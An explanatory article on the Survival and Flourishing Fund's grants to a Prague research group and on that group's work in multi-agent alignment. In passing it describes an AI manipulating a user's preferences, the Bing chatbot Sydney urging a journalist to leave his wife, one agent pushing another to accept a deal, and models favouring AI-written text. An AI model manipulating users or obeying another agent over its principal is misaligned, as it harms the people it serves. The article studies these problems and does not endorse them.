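# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague

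## The Prague group and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) is a small research group at Charles University in Prague. It studies what can go wrong when many agents interact, some of them artificial intelligence (AI) systems and others people, companies or states. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want. Much of the work on it considers one system and one set of makers at a time, but the founders of ACS doubted that the problem can be divided this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of charities for large donors. In four rounds between 2022 and 2025, it recommended that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, give the group money.

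### A university group with a nonprofit beside it

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started ACS in 2022, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as their first collaborators. Kulveit leads the group. Filan (2024) introduced him as its co-founder and principal investigator in *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He trained as a physicist. He took his doctorate at Charles University and then worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS's *Jan Kulveit*). During the Covid pandemic he also co-founded a forecasting project and advised several governments.

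The founders wanted ties to academia without depending on it entirely. The academic half of ACS sits in the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose staff range from statistical physicists and evolutionary biologists to anthropologists and phenomenologists. The founders hoped to find good critics there. They also wanted to supervise master's and doctoral theses, so that students who wanted academic careers could work on AI risk without giving up much. A nonprofit supports the other half and can pay competitive salaries and spend money more flexibly than a university department.

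The group's current size is harder to determine. In late 2025 the centre's Charles University page, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, listed six contributors to research on systems that combine human and artificial intelligence: Kulveit (the coordinator), Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík. This is plainly ACS's subject, but the page does not name the group and may omit people whom only the nonprofit employs, so six is a rough estimate.

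The nonprofit is Epistea, z.s. (the Czech abbreviation for a registered association). Kulveit and a few collaborators founded it in 2019 to do research and teaching on rationality, and ran one experimental workshop that summer. The pandemic stopped the workshops they had planned for 2020, and most of the original staff left. In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that would receive the money for her projects and keep their accounts. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, she and Kulveit rebuilt the association as an umbrella for such projects, under her leadership. At that point it had four full-time staff as well as contractors, and was funded by project grants and overhead fees from the projects it served.

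A recommendation for ACS carries Epistea's name because of SFF's rules. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires a non-profit applicant to have charity status or a host that has it. The university could perhaps have been the host instead, as Cornell is for one of its own laboratories in SFF's 2025 table. It is not, most likely because the founders wanted flexible spending.

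Epistea also receives SFF money for projects unrelated to ACS. In 2024 these were Sentinel, Simplex and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommendations for the three that add up to $710,000, many times the amount for ACS in that round. In 2025 Epistea was also the receiving charity for Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety. Adding up all the search results for "Epistea" therefore greatly overstates the Prague group's funding.

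### How the S-Process turns opinions into amounts

SFF holds little of the money that it helps to direct. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* quotes SFF's description of itself as a "virtual fund", which collects applications and arranges their evaluation while donors make the donations. Tallinn was the only donor, or "Funder", in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. Funding grew from $2.01 million in the late 2019 round, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to $34.92 million in the 2025 round.

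SFF evaluates applications through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, reads the applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* after serving on the panel, describes their task as judging how worthwhile a donation would be given Tallinn's charitable goals. For each applicant, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function, a curve that gives the value of one more dollar at every level of funding. The curve slopes down because the most valuable uses are funded first. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a researcher employed, and the fifth $50,000 might pay for a conference.

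In the 2021 version of the software, a Recommender drew this curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the point at which further money becomes useless, and how sharply the line between them bends. The line was straight by default, so an applicant with a credible use for more money than it expected to get stood to gain by asking for it. If a Recommender accepted that the applicant could use $1 million, the dollar at the $500,000 mark had half the value of the first one, whereas it had no value if the Recommender put the limit at $500,000.

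Tallinn then enters a curve of his own for each Recommender, showing how much he values deferring to that person on each additional dollar. The software combines the two sets of curves. In 2021 it worked as if the Recommenders took turns, each putting $1,000 where they saw the most value left, until the money ran out.

Suppose, for example, a funder has $60,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Vera and Karel, with half each. There are two applicants, a research group and a policy institute. Each could use up to $200,000, with the value of each additional dollar falling linearly to zero at that point. Vera values the first dollar to the group at 1 and the first dollar to the institute at 0.5. Karel values the first dollar to the institute at 1 and thinks the group is worthless. Vera's first $1,000 goes to the group and Karel's to the institute, and neither has reason to switch. When each has spent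 $30,000, Vera still values another dollar to the group at 0.85, against about 0.43 for the institute. The group ends up with $30,000, although Karel would have given it nothing.

Averaging the two opinions would have left the group with nothing. The group's first dollar has a mean value of 0.5, and the institute's has a mean value of 0.75. Even after the institute has received the whole $60,000, its next dollar is worth 0.525. How the funder divides the money between the Recommenders matters as much as their opinions. If the funder had given Vera $45,000 to direct and Karel $15,000, the group would have received $45,000 with both opinions unchanged.

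The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that the design favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results "do not especially represent the 'average' opinion of the group in any sense". A Recommender who objects strongly cannot veto a recommendation but can disown it in public, and SFF then marks the entry with an asterisk. At least two did so in 2025 over a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, which kept its recommendation of $667,000. The entries for ACS in 2024 and 2025 have no asterisk, so no Recommender publicly disowned them, though a Recommender who saw no value in the group could have left it at zero.

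Recommenders discuss the applications, interview some of the applicants and revise their curves. In 2021 the software highlighted the disagreements that most needed discussion. Tallinn revises his own curves too, and in the 2024 and 2025 rounds he could make final adjustments to the amounts. He can also fund things that the process did not endorse. Because the inputs are curves rather than fixed sums, SFF can rerun the calculation with a larger budget. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, to show other donors where additional money would have gone.

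Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, helped build the software. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* reports that the algorithms and applications have been used to distribute more than $100 million through SFF and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants. A Recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process is slow and unpleasant for applicants and Recommenders, but thought that the grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. That estimate comes from one insider, a critic of the process, and is not based on measurement.

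### Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender

Since 2024, SFF has divided its Recommenders into three panels, called tracks. The Main Track had six members in both 2024 and 2025, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life, and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF uses separate panels because it believes the left now champions one of these values and the right the other, so a single panel seeking consensus might neglect both.

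An applicant can flag its proposal for a track, but every Recommender may evaluate every eligible application, so the track names are a poor guide to what the money is for. In 2025 Recommenders crossed tracks so often that SFF called the distinction less meaningful. Freedom Track Recommenders accounted for $13.99 million of that year's recommendations, against an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million, while applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million from all the panels together. Nearly all of the 2025 recommendation for ACS came from the Freedom Track, which means that one or more of that track's three Recommenders valued the group highly, not that ACS is a project about freedom.

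The thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, is artificial. It averages the curves of all the human Recommenders with equal weight, like the averaged evaluator in the invented case above, and directs a share of the budget as any other panel member does. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, enough to help applicants with broad, mild support but too little to change the overall pattern of grants.

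### Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges

Because a round takes six to eight months, SFF also gives about 40 people, called "Speculators", budgets to approve quick grants from Tallinn's donations, sometimes within a week. The later round treats such a Speculation Grant as an advance. If the grant was *Y* and the round recommends *Z*, the applicant gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*), according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. In 2025, the researcher John Wentworth had an advance of $200,000 and a recommendation of $258,000, so he was due another $58,000. If the advance is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps it and gets nothing more. This happened in 2024 to a laboratory at the Australian National University, which had an advance of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000. SFF's tables list advances and recommendations in separate columns, and adding the two together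 counts the same money twice.

An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A Speculation Grant of $10,000 or $20,000, a common size in the tables, may show only that one Speculator wanted the panel to consider the application. Speculators still have reason to choose carefully, because their future budgets rise or fall with how highly the Recommenders later value their grants.

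SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025, and part of its recommendation for ACS that year was a Matching Pledge. A pledge pays out only as the applicant raises money from others before a deadline. The applicant picks the rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. An applicant with a $100,000 pledge at a two-to-one rate must raise $50,000 elsewhere to claim all of it, and can claim $40,000 if it raises $20,000. Donations from Tallinn or organizations he funds do not count.

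The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes how applicants who accept such terms get a boost in the calculation. The software first computes what everyone would receive without matching. It then estimates how much good each applicant's money would do with the expected outside donations included, and divides this by the good that the money would do alone. It multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by this ratio, then allocates the money again. A 2025 total that includes a pledge is therefore not directly comparable with a total from an earlier year, because part of the 2025 total is conditional and accepting the condition helped to increase it.

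### Recommendation and payment

All the figures in SFF's tables are recommendations to a donor. SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete some of the grants if they are too difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and his pledges are not legally binding. When SFF announced the 2025 results, $6.15 million of the $34.33 million had reached recipients, all of it through Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million depended on matching donations, and the remaining $18.47 million was still to be paid.

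## How much was recommended in each round, and what others gave

SFF recommended $1,207,000 for ACS between 2022 and 2025. It began with $425,000, recommended a total of $76,000 across the next four rounds, and then recommended $706,000 in the 2025 round, 58 percent of the total. SFF's sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, added $231,500 in 2023.

The table below compares each amount with the total for its round. The totals up to the first half of 2023 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the later ones come from each round's own announcement. The table leaves out a separate 2024 round for work on AI hardware.

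| Round | Recommended for ACS | Round total | ACS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $425,000 | $8.06 million | 5.3% |
| Second half of 2022 | Not listed | $10 million | – |
| First half of 2023 | Not listed | $21 million | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $12,000 (SFF only) | $9.16 million (SFF only) | 0.13% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.01 million | 0.34% |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $34.33 million | 2.1% |
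| All six rounds | $1,207,000 | About $102 million | 1.2% |

SFF gives the purpose as general support in every round that lists ACS. The group could spend the money on whatever it needed, so it is impossible to match a particular grant to a particular paper.

### A large first recommendation, then two rounds without one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for ACS in the first half of 2022, the group's first year. This was the seventh largest of the 32 recommendations listed for that round and about twice the median. ACS had no Speculation Grant in the round.

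ACS's share of 5.3 percent is slightly uncertain because the 32 amounts add up to $8.59 million, about half a million dollars more than the total on SFF's announcements page. SFF sometimes adds grants to a table after publishing it, which may explain the gap. With the larger total, ACS's share is 4.9 percent.

ACS is missing from the next two tables, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) and *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). These tables list only applicants for whom SFF recommended money. ACS may have applied and failed, or it may not have applied, with most of a $425,000 grant still to spend. The second table lists $460,000 for Epistea, but that money was for PIBBSS, a separate organisation that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems.

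### Why the 2023 figure is so small

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $12,000 for ACS in the second half of 2023, one of the smallest amounts in the round. Much of the reason is probably that Lightspeed Grants settled its amounts first, rather than that SFF's panel thought poorly of the group. Lightspeed ran at the same time as SFF's round, with different Recommenders and many of the same applicants, and SFF included Lightspeed's amounts in its own calculation to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both. By the time SFF's amounts were final, ACS already had $231,500 coming from Lightspeed, so SFF's panel had to judge what additional money would achieve.

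Suppose, for example, that a Recommender thinks a group could use $300,000, and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line from 1 for the first dollar to zero at $300,000. After a grant of $231,500, the next dollar is worth only 0.23. The Recommender would then fund an applicant whose first dollar is worth 0.25 before giving the group more, despite thinking much less of that applicant. The $12,000 is therefore weak evidence of what SFF's panel thought of ACS.

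Lightspeed's own panel evidently thought the group worth funding. Lightspeed granted it $231,500 in two tranches, the first of $185,500 and the second of $46,000. The total was the fifteenth largest Lightspeed amount in SFF's table and 2.4 percent of the programme's $9.62 million.

This was a separate evaluation of ACS, but the money came from the same donor. Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes, and SFF's table lists the Lightspeed amounts under his name. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was also a Funder in SFF's round that year. It funded four applicants, but not ACS.

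The two tranches have caused some confusion about the total, which is $243,500 for the two programmes together. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS*, a page in an online database of grants, gives $58,000 for the round, which is SFF's $12,000 plus the second Lightspeed tranche of $46,000. The database's figure of $55,000 for another applicant, Orthogonal, supports this reading, because SFF's own process recommended nothing for that group and its second Lightspeed tranche was $55,000. Adding the whole Lightspeed grant to the $58,000 for ACS counts the $46,000 twice and gives $289,500.

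A few other entries in the 2023 table could be mistaken for grants to ACS but do not belong in its total. In the $27,000 Lightspeed grant for "Acs Base Rate Forecast", "Acs" is most likely a surname, because Lightspeed labelled many grants to individuals this way ("Bhatt AI Safety Research", "Carroll Developmental Interpretability") and the row does not name Epistea as the receiving charity. Epistea also received $229,000 from Lightspeed for its own general support and $186,000 from SFF to pass on to PIBBSS.

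### From $64,000 to $706,000

For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $64,000 for ACS, with $52,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator, and $12,000 from the Freedom Track. Nothing came from the Main and Fairness Tracks. ACS had already received $40,000 of the total as a Speculation Grant, so the round added $24,000.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender allocated $1.69 million that year and gave 3.1 percent of it to ACS, about nine times the group's share of the whole round. This suggests that several Recommenders thought fairly well of ACS but nearly all of them preferred some other applicants. SFF does not publish the individual curves, so this is an inference from the totals.

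For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $689,000 for ACS from the Freedom Track, $17,000 from the Main Track, and nothing from the Fairness Track or the Synthetic Mean Recommender. ACS had the seventeenth largest of 88 recommendations. Within the Freedom Track it came fourth, behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PIBBSS and a policy centre at the RAND Corporation.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender's zero in 2025 does not establish that ACS had lost its broader appeal. If the software still worked as it did in 2021, the value a Recommender placed on the next dollar for an applicant fell as the applicant's total rose, no matter whose share of the budget the money came from. Once the Freedom Track had put several hundred thousand dollars into ACS, the average Recommender may have seen better uses for the next dollar elsewhere. In 2024 the group had only $12,000 from the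 tracks, so the next dollar was still among those the average Recommender valued most.

Part of the increase came from a bigger budget. The Freedom Track's total recommendations grew a little over fourfold, from $3.29 million to $13.99 million. But its amount for ACS grew 57-fold, and ACS's share of the total rose from 0.4 percent to 4.9 percent, so either somebody's valuation or the group's request must have changed too. The track's amount for MIRI, a much older AI safety organisation, also grew faster than the total, from $54,000 to $1,561,000.

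Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track in both years, but SFF does not name the third member in either year. The list of Recommenders therefore does not explain the change. Watson or Mowshowitz may have come to value ACS more, a different person may have held the third seat, or ACS may have asked for more money and made a better case for it. The group also published its paper on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over institutions, in 2025. That may have helped, but SFF's announcement does not connect the paper with the money.

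### The Matching Pledge

The $706,000 consisted of a $30,000 Speculation Grant, a $306,000 Matching Pledge, and $370,000 that did not depend on outside donations. The Speculation Grant may also have had a matching condition, since $0.88 million of that year's Speculation Grants did and SFF's table does not mark which ones.

ACS chose a matching rate of 1.5 and a deadline of 31 December 2025. It needed to raise $204,000 from other donors to claim the full $306,000 match, for a total of $510,000. If it had raised nothing, the 2025 recommendation would have been worth $400,000.

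These terms were fairly generous to the group. Of the 29 pledges in the round, 22 had a rate of 1, and only one applicant had a higher rate than ACS. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which chose a rate of 0.25, needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to claim its $696,000. But ACS's deadline was the earliest in the table, and only three other applicants shared it.

A high rate also meant a smaller boost in SFF's calculation, because each pledged dollar brought in less outside money. Judging roughly from the final amounts, the full $204,000 of outside donations would have raised ACS's total from $706,000 to $910,000, or by 29%. The good done would have grown by less than that, since later dollars do less good than earlier ones. A boost of this size could have moved ACS ahead of some close competitors, but it probably explains only a small part of the rise from $64,000.

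SFF's table gives the size of the pledge, not the amount ACS claimed. If ACS claimed all $306,000, donors other than Tallinn must have given it at least $204,000.

### Adding up the money

The four SFF recommendations total $1,207,000, or $901,000 without the conditional Matching Pledge. Adding the Lightspeed grant brings these totals to $1,438,500 and $1,132,500.

Tallinn also gives money through SFF without any application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes a group of Tallinn, two SFF advisers and a few anonymous voters that picks the recipients. Its list for 2024 has 28 entries worth about $16.6 million, not far below the total for that year's main round. ACS is not on the list. Tallinn could easily have given ACS much more than $64,000 that year through the committee, though its members may never have discussed the group.

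### What Recommenders have said about ACS

SFF publishes amounts without the arguments behind them, but it lets Recommenders share their own views and inputs. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) listed ACS among many organisations that he believes are doing good work. He had served on SFF panels in 2021, 2024 and 2025, so he took no part in the group's first two recommendations. He found even more high-quality applications in 2025 than the year before, and wrote that many applicants were growing beyond the panel's ability to support them. ACS got its largest recommendation that year, when, by his account, competition was strong.

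A place on Mowshowitz's list is a public endorsement from one of the three people on the Freedom Track, but it does not show how much of the $689,000 came from his share of the budget. Mowshowitz (2026) said in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time to update the list this season, so there is no newer edition to compare it with.

The next evidence should come from SFF's 2026 round. SFF says Recommenders on every track can again evaluate every guaranteed eligible application, so ACS would not have to rely on the Freedom Track. SFF expected the main results in September 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December.

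## Hierarchical agency and alignment among many agents

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) announced itself in 2022, in the same half-year as SFF's first recommendation, and described itself as fully funded and about to hire. The announcement started from what it called an "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and an AI system, or an AI company and a government. The founders of ACS expected the problems at different boundaries to affect each other strongly. For example, a system that is very good at persuading people might do exactly what its makers want and still disrupt the politics on which any regulation of AI depends. Researchers usually pick one boundary and assume that the problems at the others are separate, or that a well-aligned AI will solve them later.

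The founders proposed three projects. The first was a mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. The second concerned what an AI should do when a person it serves has conflicting desires. The third was to study "ecosystems" of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over, and whether such an ecosystem could develop goals that nobody gave it.

By late 2025 the emphasis had moved towards experiments and society at large. Kulveit (2025), in *ACS is hiring*, advertised for a fellow to study gradual disempowerment, a researcher on the "psychology and sociology" of language models, and a machine learning researcher to turn ideas about AI psychology into experiments. The second job covers how models describe themselves and how ideologies spread between them. None of the three is mainly about the mathematics of nested agents, the first project in 2022, though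 Kulveit's profile at MATS still lists "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales" among his interests. The advertised pay was $80,000 to $300,000 a year, so the $706,000 that SFF recommended in 2025 would pay two to eight researchers for a year, before other costs.

### An objection to the whole approach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the premise in a comment on the announcement. He argued that the boundary between developers and a single AI is far harder and far more lethal than any other, and that the skills needed to work on it have almost nothing in common with politics. In his view, people who cannot make progress on the technical problem turn to a problem that looks more solvable, then draw a diagram that makes the two look related.

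Kulveit replied that Yudkowsky was imagining a sudden jump from systems too weak to matter to systems that kill everyone. He argued that if capabilities grow more smoothly, the most powerful AI will still be weaker than the rest of the world combined, which will resist a takeover. He also expected politics to have changed a great deal by then, partly because of AI. Kulveit accepted that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work under Yudkowsky's assumptions.

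Another commenter fairly objected that Kulveit had bundled several claims under the word "continuity". Progress could be slow, for instance, without ever producing a model that is too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to help much with alignment. Smooth progress makes the other boundaries matter more, but it does not make the boundary between developers and their AI any easier to handle, so the ACS agenda is better understood as adding to the usual problem than as replacing it.

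### What a theory of companies and employees would need

Hierarchical agency occurs when an agent, such as a company, is made up of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) called it the most ambitious direction of his recent work. He explained it in an edited conversation with the AI model Claude because his attempts at an ordinary introduction had never got past the draft stage.

His test for an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something counts as an agent if a short description in terms of beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. A company usually passes the test too, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably does not, even though each shopper does.

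Suppose a company wants to double its sales, and one of its engineers, Petra, wants interesting work and free evenings. Influence runs upwards when Petra and her colleagues change what the company tries to do, through their skills, complaints or resignations. It runs downwards when the company hires, promotes and trains people so that they care more about sales. Petra's team may have aims of its own and compete with the company for her loyalty. A theory would have to represent goals and beliefs at all these levels, including goals that one level has about another.

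Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two rival companies. It could include Petra's company as another player facing her, but the model would then leave out that she is part of the company. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, covers the upward direction. If the employees' preferences are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, a voting rule *F* turns them into a collective preference *U* = *F*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). The formula treats the employees' preferences as given, so it cannot represent a company that works to change them. Its output is also a decision or a contract rather than another agent, so the theory cannot be applied again one level up.

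Now suppose the company's training succeeds so well that Petra cares only about sales. Her preferences match the company's, so the formula shows perfect agreement, and she would say she approves if asked. Kulveit's own example is a cult, whose members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group even though they endorse what it does. He wants a theory that can express that loss and can also describe a good family, where belonging gives the members more power over their lives.

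Kulveit requires a theory in which agents at every level are the same type of mathematical object and have something like goals and beliefs. The theory must also be rich enough to represent real conflicts between levels. He has looked at other candidates. In models of markets, traders affect the price and the price affects traders, but traders can interact only by buying and selling. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, offer flexible ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment, but the objects in them have no goals.

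The most serious objection is that there may be no single theory to find. One commenter on the 2022 announcement pointed out that economists have a great deal of game theory about firms, managers and employees but have not found simple general solutions. A commenter on the 2024 post added that researchers in economics and psychology use mathematics for parts of a system and combine many tools to understand the whole. Another warned, with physics in mind, that the rules can change completely between small and large scales, in which case a theory with the same rules at every level would be wrong.

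Kulveit argues that AI developers will need precise specifications. For example, a developer could use ordinary words to specify that a model should be trained to find what it reads less surprising, but the result would depend on what the model takes "surprising" to mean, and heavy training could distort that meaning. A formula for the distance between two probability distributions would be harder to distort. He wants similarly exact definitions of a fair way to let values develop, or of a whole that is kind to its parts. His example shows why a formalism would be useful, but it is not evidence that one exists. He also compares the field to the study of conflict before game theory, when few people expected mathematics to help. The comparison is encouraging, but game theory is a single success chosen in hindsight.

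No one appears to have published a formalism that meets all his requirements. In 2024 he wrote that he knew of none, and he ended the post with a promise to continue. A few others work on similar questions, including Richard Ngo, who has written about a "scale-free" theory of agency. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that this wider area of research has five to ten full-time staff.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a very simple model of when a group counts as one agent. In this model, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and wants would make it strictly the best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. Flipping can make sense for each player alone, for example if each believes that the other will exploit any predictable choice. But both flipping cannot be strictly the best joint choice for the pair, because its value is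 an average over the four definite results, and an average cannot beat all four. So when both flip, each player counts as an agent but the pair does not. If both simply choose heads, the pair can count as an agent too. The model defines exactly when a group counts as an agent, but it does not describe a company that changes what its employees want.

### When the user disagrees with himself

The same difficulty arises inside one person. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) pointed out that alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it means depends on the human as well as the AI. In the group's simple model, a person has several parts that want different things and share a picture of the world, and some procedure settles what the person does.

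Suppose Pavel wants to sleep but also wants to watch another episode of a series, and at eleven at night he usually watches. An assistant that acts on whichever want prevails will play the episode. If it treats each want as a separate instruction, it can't carry out both. It could instead look for a compromise that can't be changed to satisfy one want more without satisfying the other less, perhaps half the episode now and the rest tomorrow. All three are reasonable readings of "do what Pavel wants", and alignment proposals often adopt one without discussing the others.

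Even an AI that is well aligned under some definitions would have a reason to make its user's wants more consistent, because consistent wants are easier to satisfy. It might, for example, gradually talk Pavel out of enjoying television. The founders of ACS thought this kind of pressure could be dangerous and that too few people were studying it.

Kulveit told Filan that the same problem helps to explain the behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw this as plain misalignment. Kulveit did not dispute that, but noted that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging and helpful, and that the journalist, who presumably wanted a good story, got a famous one. This reading would be hard to disprove, because almost anything a chatbot does will satisfy somebody's desire. Kulveit instead concludes from this that calling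 a system "aligned" means very little until someone specifies how to settle conflicts between desires.

Yudkowsky had long before proposed a solution, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit objects that there are no equations for how those wants should develop. Some critics doubt the problem itself. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that a human mind is poorly described as a collection of agents, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reviewer who proposed the coin-flip model suggested that a good theory might even allow alignment researchers to treat each person as a single agent. But Pavel's problem arises whenever someone has conflicting wants and no agreed way to rank them, even if the mind is not made up of agents.

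### Language models as systems that predict and act

Kulveit's preferred starting point for the missing mathematics is active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly processes the errors in those predictions. It can reduce an error by changing the prediction or by acting to make it true. For example, if you expect to be holding a cup of tea and your hand is empty, you can pick up the cup. Certain expectations, such as a normal body temperature, hardly change, so they work like goals and drive action. Kulveit likes the theory because it expresses beliefs and goals in the same terms and lets influence run both up and down a hierarchy.

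Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, applied the theory to large language models. During initial training, a model receives text much as an animal receives sensations, and learns to predict it. The model's output later affects the world when people publish its text or follow its advice, but the model does not quickly learn from those effects. Kulveit and his co-authors concluded that language models otherwise fit the theory and mainly lack a fast loop between acting and perceiving. They expected developers to close this loop, and wrote that the possible consequences included greater self-awareness and a drive to change the world to fit the model's predictions.

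Part of the loop has since closed, because a model working as a software agent receives the result of each command before it writes the next one, though its trained weights normally stay the same while it works. Whether this produces the drive that Kulveit and his co-authors described depends on the more disputed half of active inference. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists broadly accept that the brain predicts its inputs, but not that the same mechanism controls action. Filan pressed him on this, saying that someone who expects to see a cup in his hand should not be satisfied by looking at a picture of one, so perception and action seem to need different treatment. Kulveit saw no clear problem, but he called the theory unfinished and compared it to quantum physics in the 1920s.

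The group also studies how models interact with each other, using InterLab, software it wrote to run many such experiments. One test case is a car sale in which an AI agent negotiates for each side. Developers train assistants to be helpful and follow instructions, which is a weakness in a buyer's agent when the seller's agent calls the deal amazing and tells it to accept.

### Do language models favour text by language models?

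The group's best-known experiment tested whether people will be at a disadvantage when AI systems make the choices. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), whose six authors include Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit, borrowed its design from studies of hiring discrimination, where researchers send employers identical applications under different names. The team paired human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same item and asked a language model to choose between the items.

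They used product advertisements, abstracts of scientific papers and summaries of film plots. Five models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, each wrote a version of every text, and the same five then made the choices. The models compared each pair in both orders. The percentages below are averages over all 25 combinations of writer and chooser, calculated from figures that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reconstructed from the study's public data.

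| Kind of text | Items | Valid choices | AI-written version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 109 | 5,419 | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | 100 | 4,779 | 61% |
| Film summaries | 250 | 11,630 | 63% |

These figures alone would not show bias, since the AI-written texts might be better. Human research assistants therefore also chose between the texts, without knowing who had written what. For product descriptions by GPT-4, the humans chose the AI version 36 percent of the time, and the five models chose it 77 to 95 percent of the time. In every product comparison with human data, the models chose the AI version at least 26 percentage points more often than the humans did.

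The evidence is weaker for scientific abstracts. An earlier version of *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human judges also liked GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time. It called the result for papers inconclusive. The human figure includes "no preference" answers in the total, whereas the models' percentages leave out invalid answers. Excluding the "no preference" answers raises the human figure to about 65 percent, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4 on the same abstracts. This gap is much smaller than the one for products.

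The human comparison was small, and the 2024 version of the paper called it preliminary. The paper also acknowledged that the models might choose better than people by noticing real signs of quality. For the products, it described this as less likely than bias because the human judges mostly preferred the human-written descriptions, which suggests that the AI-written ones held no signs of quality that people could notice.

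Many of the models also strongly favored either the first text or the second. In the runs with usable records, Żatuchin found that order alone decided 40 percent of the items in a typical run. This probably makes the preference for AI text look smaller than it is, because a model that always picks the first text will choose the AI version exactly half the time when it sees both orders, regardless of the writing.

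The models seem to favour AI prose in general. The title of the 2024 version referred to models favouring "their own" content, but the data do not support that narrower claim. Żatuchin, who works at an Estonian university and at the company Rankfor.AI, tested whether each model favoured its own writing more than the other models did. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three.

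When models share this bias, one AI-polished text works on every buyer's assistant, and people who write for themselves are at a disadvantage. If each model favoured only its own writing, a seller would need a different text for each assistant. Laurito and his co-authors compared the cost of using a model to a tax on fair participation in the market.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Żatuchin reanalysed the original choices. The closest newer evidence is Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which tested models on job applicants' résumés. According to the version of its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred their own résumés to those written by humans, even when content quality was controlled,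 and the measured bias ranged from 68 to 88 percent. This supports the main finding in a setting with more at stake. The paper also found that models preferred their own résumés to those written by other models. That does not directly contradict Żatuchin, because Laurito and his co-authors never asked a model to choose between two AI-written texts.

### What counts as one AI

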